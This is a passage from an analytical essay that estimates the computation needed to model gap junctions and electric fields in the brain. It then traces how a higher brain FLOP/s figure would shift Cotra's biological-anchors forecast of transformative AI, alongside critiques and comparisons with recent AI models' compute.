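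Gap junctions do seem to serve largely to synchronize neurons. In the inferior olive, a brainstem nucleus that sends error signals to the cerebellum, neurons without the main neuronal connexin still oscillate but don't stay synchronized. Blocking or removing the junctions also interferes with motor learning, according to the review *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses*. But gap junctions have other roles. *Electrical Synapses Enhance and Accelerate Interneuron Recruitment* (Alcami 2018) found that inhibitory cells in the cerebellum fired sooner and faster when a coupled partner was strongly excited at the same time. Carlsmith cites a coupled network in the mouse retina that registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever its speed. These roles make gap junctions more important to what the brain does, but a model computes the current through them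 with the same short equation whatever role they play.

The more serious objection concerns how often a gap junction must be updated. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations that perform tasks, leaves gap junctions out of his models. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), he expects that adding them would not substantially increase the computation, because they are uncommon. He also says that a gap junction can be modelled as a connection that updates at every time-step. Carlsmith saw that such frequent updates could be a problem. If a chemical synapse receives one spike per second and the model runs in steps of one millisecond, each gap junction needs about 1,000 times as many updates as each synapse. Gap junctions would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses for their updates not to dominate. At Carlsmith's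 lower firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second, the factor is 10,000.

As with the other signals he leaves out, Carlsmith bases his guess that gap junctions add nothing substantial mainly on how experts treat them. He also lists them among the mechanisms about which the specific arguments leave him most uncertain. Experts may have neglected them for a more practical reason. Hahne, Helias and colleagues (2015) write in *A unified framework for spiking and gap-junction interactions in distributed neuronal network simulations* that brain-scale simulations lacked gap junctions because nobody had an efficient way to compute them on large parallel computers. They add that neuroscientists used to regard gap junctions as a primitive form of signalling found mostly in invertebrates, until molecular studies found them across much of the mammalian brain. The number of couplings is therefore a better guide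 to how much computing power gap junctions need than how often modellers include them.

### Counting the couplings

Suppose that a tenth of the brain's 10^11 neurons have gap junctions, with 10 to 100 partners each. Each coupling belongs to two cells, so there are 5×10^10 to 5×10^11 couplings. Updating one takes a subtraction to find the voltage difference, a multiplication by the conductance, and two more steps to add the current to one cell and take it from the other. Allowing 5 FLOPs leaves one to spare:

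5×10^10 to 5×10^11 couplings × 1,000 steps per second × 5 FLOPs = 2.5×10^14 to 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s

With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the result is ten times higher. Gap junctions alone would require 10^17 FLOP/s at one-millisecond steps only if the brain had 2×10^13 couplings, or about 400 partners per neuron. At 0.1-millisecond steps, 40 partners per neuron would be enough.

Measured numbers are mostly far below 400. Jordan, Helias and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Communication in Distributed Simulations of Spiking Neuronal Networks With Gap Junctions*, cite an estimate of about 60 partners per cortical cell, compared with several thousand chemical connections. They note that the junctions mainly join inhibitory interneurons, cells that act on their local circuit, and reach no further than about half a millimetre. *The Anterolateral Barrel Subfield Differs from the Posteromedial Barrel Subfield*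 reports far fewer junctions in a rodent's touch cortex, with averages of 5.1 and 9.6 per cell for two types of interneuron. That count covered junctions within one class of interneuron, so it may have missed others. Hatch, Mendis and colleagues (2017), in *Gap Junctions Link Regular-Spiking and Fast-Spiking Interneurons in Layer 5 Somatosensory Cortex*, found that coupling in young mice was as likely between two classes as within either one.

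Pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, rarely have gap junctions with one another. *Electrotonic Coupling between Pyramidal Neurons in the Neocortex* describes recordings from about 2,000 neighbouring pairs in rats and ferrets. Ten pairs, or 0.5%, were coupled, compared with more than 50% for interneurons. If each pyramidal cell had 1,000 neighbours close enough to couple with, it would be coupled to about five of them.

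The inferior olive is an extreme case, since its neurons probably form the most strongly coupled network in the adult human brain, according to *Role of the olivo-cerebellar complex in motor learning and control*. Even there, *Using subthreshold events to characterize the functional architecture of the electrically coupled inferior olive network* estimates that each neuron connects to only about 20 others. In *How inhibitory and excitatory inputs gate output of the inferior olive*, another group filled 20 olive cells with a dye that can cross gap junctions, and it spread to an average of 5.1 neighbours and at most 27. Both groups used tissue slices, and slicing cuts some connections, so the true numbers may be higher. The retina matters less to the total because it has only about 10^8 neurons. If each had 400 partners, modelling them in one-millisecond steps would take 10^14 FLOP/s.

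None of these cortical counts comes from human tissue, so any human figure is an extrapolation. The human cortex has 10 to 20 billion neurons. If a fifth of them are inhibitory interneurons with 60 partners each, there are 6×10^10 to 1.2×10^11 couplings. The table compares this estimate with ones based on more generous assumptions.

| Assumption | Couplings | FLOP/s at 1 ms steps | FLOP/s at 0.1 ms steps |
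|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical interneurons, 60 partners each | 6×10^10 to 1.2×10^11 | 3×10^14 to 6×10^14 | 3×10^15 to 6×10^15 |
| A tenth of all neurons, 10 to 100 partners each | 5×10^10 to 5×10^11 | 2.5×10^14 to 2.5×10^15 | 2.5×10^15 to 2.5×10^16 |
| Every neuron, 20 partners, as in the olive | 10^12 | 5×10^15 | 5×10^16 |
| Every neuron, 60 partners | 3×10^12 | 1.5×10^16 | 1.5×10^17 |
| Every neuron, 400 partners | 2×10^13 | 10^17 | 10^18 |

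Gap junctions would push the estimate above the top of Carlsmith's central range only if nearly every neuron were as well connected as a cortical interneuron and the model also used very short time steps. But his lowest estimate for chemical synapses is 10^13 FLOP/s, and the gap junctions in the first row of the table need 30 to 60 times that even at one-millisecond steps. Gap junctions are therefore rare enough to fit within his range, but they would account for most of the compute in a model that otherwise needs only 10^13 FLOP/s.

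### What simulators pay

These sums cover only the coupling equation. Simulators must also keep coupled cells consistent with each other, which can take much more arithmetic than the equation.

*Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* describes how NEST, a widely used simulator of large neural networks, updates neurons every 0.1 milliseconds but updates chemical synapses only when a spike arrives. Chemical signals also arrive after a delay, often about a millisecond, so the simulator can compute each neuron separately for that long before the neurons exchange spikes. Gap junctions have no such delay, and the voltage of each connected cell depends at every moment on its partner's.

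The simplest remedy is to read the coupled neuron's voltage at the start of each step and hold it fixed until the next. Hahne and colleagues demonstrated the error this causes by coupling two identical neurons that received identical input. Their voltages should always match, so no current should flow between them. But the simulator compares one cell's changing voltage with an out-of-date value for the other, and the false difference produces a current that delays the spikes. The timing was still unsatisfactory even with steps of 0.001 milliseconds.

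Hahne and colleagues therefore had NEST compute the same stretch of time repeatedly. In the first pass, NEST calculates each neuron's voltage as if its partners' voltages stayed constant. It then sends the resulting voltage curve to the neuron's partners and repeats the calculation with the new curves. It stops when the results barely change between passes or when it reaches a maximum number of passes, 15 by default.

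Each pass solves the neuron's own equations again, which takes far more arithmetic than the coupling. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^6 FLOP/s for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, five extra passes for 10^10 coupled neurons would need 5×10^16 FLOP/s. This is 20 to 200 times as much as the coupling equation needs at one-millisecond steps, but still within the central range. Fifteen extra passes would need 1.5×10^17 FLOP/s, slightly above that range. A model that only has to match the brain's performance could probably use fewer passes, because the default stopping rule requires agreement to within a ten-thousandth of a millivolt. Hahne and colleagues also found the simpler method accurate enough for networks with weak coupling.

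Gap junctions can also rule out the neuron models that need the least compute. Many simple models record a spike as an event at one instant and ignore its shape. This works for chemical synapses, but the current through a gap junction depends on the whole rise and fall of the voltage, including the dip after a spike, which a threshold unit doesn't model. Replacing threshold units with Hodgkin-Huxley models for a tenth of the brain's neurons would take 10^16 FLOP/s before any repeated passes, and a simpler model that still traces the spike would take less. Carlsmith's high estimate already includes a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, so this affects only the lower estimates.

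Much of the slowdown that simulators report doesn't come from arithmetic. When Hahne and colleagues simulated about three million neurons on a supercomputer, each joined to 60 others by gap junctions, the junctions made a single pass take 2.5 times as long. Most of the extra time went to moving data, because every processor received the voltage curves of every neuron, including those it didn't need. Sending all these curves also filled the computer's communication buffers. They projected that gap junctions between inhibitory cells would cut the largest network NEST could simulate from 800 million neurons to 20 million.

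Jordan and colleagues later changed NEST so that it sends each curve only to the processors that need it. A network of about 600,000 neurons with 36 million gap junctions then ran more than 20 times faster, with the same equations for the neurons and junctions. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out communication between processors, but in a real simulation it may matter more than FLOP/s. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. It also describes the functional importance of gap junctions as poorly understood.

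### Non-linear dynamics

Stephen Larson disputes the assumption that gap junctions are simple. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he says they can contribute to non-linear and nearly chaotic behaviour in a network, and that more non-linear systems generally take more computation to simulate.

Hahne and colleagues simulated 500 inhibitory neurons with an average of 60 gap junctions each. With a conductance of 0.3 nanosiemens per junction, the neurons fired irregularly. At 0.7 they fired together, and at 0.54 the network switched randomly between the two patterns. But the junctions in this model are linear. The non-linearity comes from the neurons, whose equations the simulator has to solve anyway, so the extra computation comes from shorter time steps or more passes.

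Chaos would be a bigger problem if the goal were to predict every spike, because tiny errors grow until the simulation and the real network diverge. Matching the brain's performance shouldn't require such exact prediction, because the brain's own noise disturbs its spikes, and its performance presumably doesn't depend on one exact sequence.

The strength of real junctions also changes. In rat inferior olive cells, 50 rounds of stimulation at one per second weakened coupling in nine of ten pairs, by 47% on average, according to *Synaptically Induced Long-Term Modulation of Electrical Coupling in the Inferior Olive*. A model would have to let the conductance change with activity. With 5×10^11 couplings and 10 FLOPs per update, updating each coupling once a second would take 5×10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's lowest budget.

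### Electric fields

Neurons can also affect one another without any junction, because their activity creates weak electric fields that shift the voltages of nearby cells. Neuroscientists call these ephaptic effects. In the clearest demonstration that Carlsmith cites, Chiang and colleagues (2019) separated two pieces of hippocampal tissue so that no synapse could connect them. A wave of activity still crossed the gap, and it stopped when the researchers cancelled the electric field.

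It is less clear whether these fields do anything useful in a living brain. Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) measured voltage shifts of less than 0.5 mV, while a resting neuron is about 15 mV below its firing threshold. In their experiments on brain slices, these shifts could still influence when cells fired, especially if the field changed slowly. But a neuron in a living brain also receives hundreds of synaptic currents that are mostly absent in a slice, and these may outweigh the effect. Anthony Zador thinks ephaptic signalling is very unlikely to be important to the brain's information processing.

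If electric field effects are important, the computing power needed to model them depends on how finely the model must represent the field. Open Philanthropy's notes record Pearlmutter's view that the effects would be "in the noise", since one number could cover thousands of synapses. One number per 1,000 synapses would mean 10^11 to 10^12 numbers. Updating each one every millisecond at 10 FLOPs per update would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within the central range but not negligible.

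Simulating the field directly could take much more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that an emulation would have to divide the space around the cells into small elements and compute the field in each. The brain's volume is a little over 10^15 cubic micrometres. With cubes 10 micrometres wide, one calculation of 10 FLOPs per cube every millisecond comes to about 10^16 FLOP/s. Solving for the field may take several such calculations per step. With cubes one micrometre wide, the total for one calculation per step rises to about 10^19 FLOP/s. That much detail would be hard to justify, because the field arises from, and acts on, whole groups of cells.

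## What a higher brain estimate would do to the biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She first estimated how many FLOPs the training would take with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck to progress. She based the training estimate on six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and a change in the brain's estimated FLOP/s would shift some of them much more than others.

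Her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. A process can fit within Carlsmith's central range and still be large compared with that figure. Modeling gap junctions between cortical interneurons in one-millisecond steps would add at most 60% to her estimate, but updating ten slow variables at every synapse once a second would take 10 to 100 times her entire estimate. A thousandfold increase, to 10^18, would require something like recomputing a separate calcium level at every synapse every millisecond.

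### How the brain figure enters each anchor

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Cotra allows about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, for someone to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOPs

She expected AI training to be much less efficient than a child's learning, so she put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOPs. She then ruled out anything below 10^23, roughly what it took to train the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and gave less weight to amounts up to 10^27. She reasoned that companies could already afford runs not much bigger than AlphaStar's and would have built transformative AI if runs of that size were enough. This raised the median to about 10^28.

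Three neural-network anchors assume that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s. That is ten times the brain figure, to allow for the state of machine learning in 2020, with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. The training formula is:

Training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model's FLOP/s, and P is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. H is the horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. K × P^0.8 is the number of pieces of feedback it needs, where K is a constant. The three anchors differ only in H, which has a median of 32 seconds for the short horizon, about nine hours for the medium and about a year for the long.

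In the networks of 2020, the parameter count P grew in proportion to the model's FLOP/s, F, so a higher brain estimate raises both F and the amount of training data needed. A tenfold increase in the estimate multiplies F by 10 and the data by 10^0.8, so training takes 63 times as much compute. A thousandfold increase multiplies training compute by about 250,000. Cotra rounds this relationship to two orders of magnitude of training compute for each order of magnitude of model FLOP/s.

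The genome anchor uses the same formula but fixes P at 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Only F changes, so the training compute rises in proportion to the estimate of the brain's computing power.

The evolution anchor hardly involves the human brain. It adds up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, and most of those animals were tiny. Cotra assumed 10^21 creatures alive at a time, each performing about 10^4 FLOP/s like a nematode, for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOPs. A higher brain estimate would raise this anchor only if the reason for it applied to small nervous systems as well as large brains. The omitted processes may matter even more in a worm than in a person. The *C. elegans* peptide network described earlier could need up to 15,000 receptor variables. Updating each once a second at 10 FLOPs would take 150,000 FLOP/s, 15 times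 what Cotra allowed for the whole animal. She also noted that simulating early animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons, and she left the anchor high partly to make up for such gaps.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOPs | Brain figure × 10 | Brain figure × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | × 63 | × 250,000 |
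| Genome | 10% | 3×10^33 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3×10^34 | × 63 | × 250,000 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | × 63 | × 250,000 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | × 1 to 10 | × 1 to 1,000 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

These weights would change if the brain estimate changed. Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it implied that a company could soon train a transformative model for an affordable sum. With a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s, the anchor's median would be about 10^30 FLOPs, or $10 trillion at her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOPs per dollar. That would remove the objection, and the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest, would deserve more weight. The long-horizon anchor would rise to 2.5×10^43 FLOPs, which would put the evolution anchor below it if that anchor had stayed at 10^41. Both effects make the overall shift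 smaller than the table suggests.

### From orders of magnitude to years

If a training run needs more computation, the forecast date moves later by the time affordable computing takes to catch up. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the growth rates that Cotra assumed from 2025. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, spending on the largest run doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Together these trends multiply effective computing by 2.1 to 2.5 a year, or by ten in about three years.

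Another account of her model gives nearly the same rate. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, her assumptions provide 10^13 times more computation over 30 years than the largest projects of 2020 had. A factor of about 10^3 comes from a single jump in spending, from $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, which leaves a factor of 10^10, or ten every three years.

Growth since 2020 has been faster. Hadshar cites an analysis in which the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and a December 2022 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given result every nine months. At those rates, effective computing grows about tenfold a year.

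| Rise in training FLOPs | Delay at Cotra's rates | Delay at the rates measured by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 3 years | 1 year |
| × 63 | 5 years | 2 years |
| × 1,000 | 8 to 9 years | 3 years |
| × 250,000 | 14 to 17 years | 5 years |

The last column can't apply for decades, because spending would outgrow the economy. Cotra capped spending on the largest run at 1% of the leading country's GDP. By her figures, the United States would reach that cap in the late 2040s. After that, a factor of ten takes about 3.5 to 4.6 years. Her 2020 forecast had a median of 2050, so most of any delay would fall in this slower period. If the shifts are averaged using her weights, a tenfold rise in the brain figure would move the median to the mid-2050s, and a thousandfold rise to between 2065 and the early 2070s.

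That is a real change, but other inputs matter as much or more. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution for training computation spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Choosing the long horizon over the short one adds seven orders of magnitude, while raising the brain estimate a thousandfold adds 5.4. Growth rates matter even more. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with inputs from a 2022 tournament of forecasters with strong track records, who expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and prices to halve every 4.1. This moved the median date to about 2090 with no change to the brain estimate. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes Cotra's own probabilities of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive assumptions.

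### A far later forecast, and a case for ignoring the brain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They write that Carlsmith's four methods converge on a range of about 10^15 to 10^21, which would put their own estimate near the top. But those two numbers come from Carlsmith's separate credences about how much computing power is enough and how much is required, not from a range of estimates, and he doesn't say that the methods converge. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina or visual cortex, treats the energy argument as an upper bound, and says he has not vetted the estimates based on communication within the brain.

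Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add five orders of magnitude to Cotra's 10^15. Three are for the complexity of neurons, based on the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cell. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that a synapse would not need hundreds of proteins if a single number could describe its function. But many of those proteins may be there for maintenance, and a count of parts is a poor guide to FLOPs, as Carlsmith's example of the V100's transistors showed. The other two orders are for the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Carlsmith already counts this computation at every time-step, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that he and Cotra overlook it.

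With their figure, a human-level system would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, compared with about $2.50 at 10^15 FLOP/s. The limit they set is between these costs, since they require AI to do nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour. But a lower brain estimate would still leave their forecast low. They multiply ten probabilities to reach 0.4% by 2043, and the one for running costs is 16%. Raising it to 100% would bring the total to only 2.5%. Also assuming enough chips and power, which they give 46%, would bring it to about 5%. The rest of their pessimism comes from steps such as inventing the algorithms, building good robots, and avoiding war and regulation.

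Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, criticized the anchors in 2021. He argued that knowing how much computation the brain does is almost no help in predicting how much AI will need, because a machine would use its computing power differently. Similarly, nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts, as the brain does. If he is right, the forecast should not depend on how much computation the brain does through neuropeptides, gap junctions or even spikes.

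Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that algorithmic progress steadily reduces the computation a task needs. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, recounts one of his examples. On Cotra's assumptions, researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. But in 2006 they were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

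Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this critique addressed assumptions Cotra had not made about how developers would build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees that the method has most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised with him. He still finds it useful for bounding the date, because if an expensive, unimaginative approach would work once computing is cheap enough, a better idea can only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

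This is the logic of Carlsmith's brick bridge. On this reading, a higher brain figure makes the late bound later but is little evidence about how early transformative AI could arrive. The reply depends on the unimaginative approach working at all, and Yudkowsky's Go example gives some reason to doubt that it would. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She listed the possibility that "the human brain is much more powerful than we think" among the ways that amount could fall short, so her forecast already allows for some error of this kind.

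Events since 2020 have favoured earlier dates. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, partly because newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one in her original estimate, large companies paid less for them, and developers used more of their capacity. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits her with foreseeing the AI boom but says that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He writes that most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

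### What current AI needs

Carlsmith's estimate is about performing tasks, so AI systems that perform them can test it without any neuroscience. One of his examples was a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a six-hour university mathematics competition. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. That is just short of perfect, on problems almost a year old. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable, but their developers don't publish their sizes, while DeepSeek's model is open. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. At two FLOPs per parameter and 50 tokens per second, it needs:

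2 × 3.7×10^10 × 50 = 3.7×10^12 FLOP/s

This is about a third of the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but it covers only one attempt at a time and leaves out the computation needed to attend to earlier text, which grows as a document gets longer. DeepSeek got its score from a search that began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and checked each of them 64 times. If each proof and each check took 10,000 tokens, that first round for all 12 problems would average 1.7×10^15 FLOP/s over six hours. Further rounds of revision could raise the figure about a hundredfold, so on the hardest problems this system may use about as much computing power as the top of Carlsmith's central range for the brain.

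Carlsmith's coding example allows an hour. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough to generate about 49 million tokens with a model of this size, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Refereeing a paper for *Nature* is harder to score, because there is no answer key and referees often disagree. Carlsmith allows a week for it, which is enough for about 8 billion tokens, so a model that could write a good review would be unlikely to run out.

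These systems have no simulated neuropeptides, glia or gap junctions. When one of them performs a task, its FLOP/s are enough for that task, however the brain does it. This is direct evidence for Carlsmith's claim of sufficiency, and it doesn't depend on how complicated a synapse is. It is also evidence against such tasks requiring 10^20 FLOP/s, although the brain itself might still use that much.

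Training gives a similar comparison. DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it developed DeepSeekMath-V2, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, that took about 3×10^24 FLOPs, or three human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOPs, or 500 lifetimes. If algorithms improved at Epoch's rate for the five years after 2020, that run was equivalent to about 5×10^28 FLOPs with 2020 algorithms, the unit Cotra uses. This is above her median for the lifetime anchor and 1/200 of her median for the short-horizon anchor. AI has not multiplied economic growth tenfold, so such runs don't show that the lifetime anchor was right. But if the brain performs 10^18 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took only half a lifetime's computation.

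The comparison is much less favorable to AI on data. Cotra estimated that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens equaled about 100 lifetimes of reading. V3's 14.8 trillion come to about 5,000. If slow signals such as the dopamine in Marblestone's learning rule help people learn from far fewer examples, leaving them out might not increase the compute needed to run a trained model, but it could make the model need thousands of times more experience. Carlsmith's question covers tasks such as learning an unfamiliar skill over several weeks, and a model that must first read for many lifetimes has not yet done that task.
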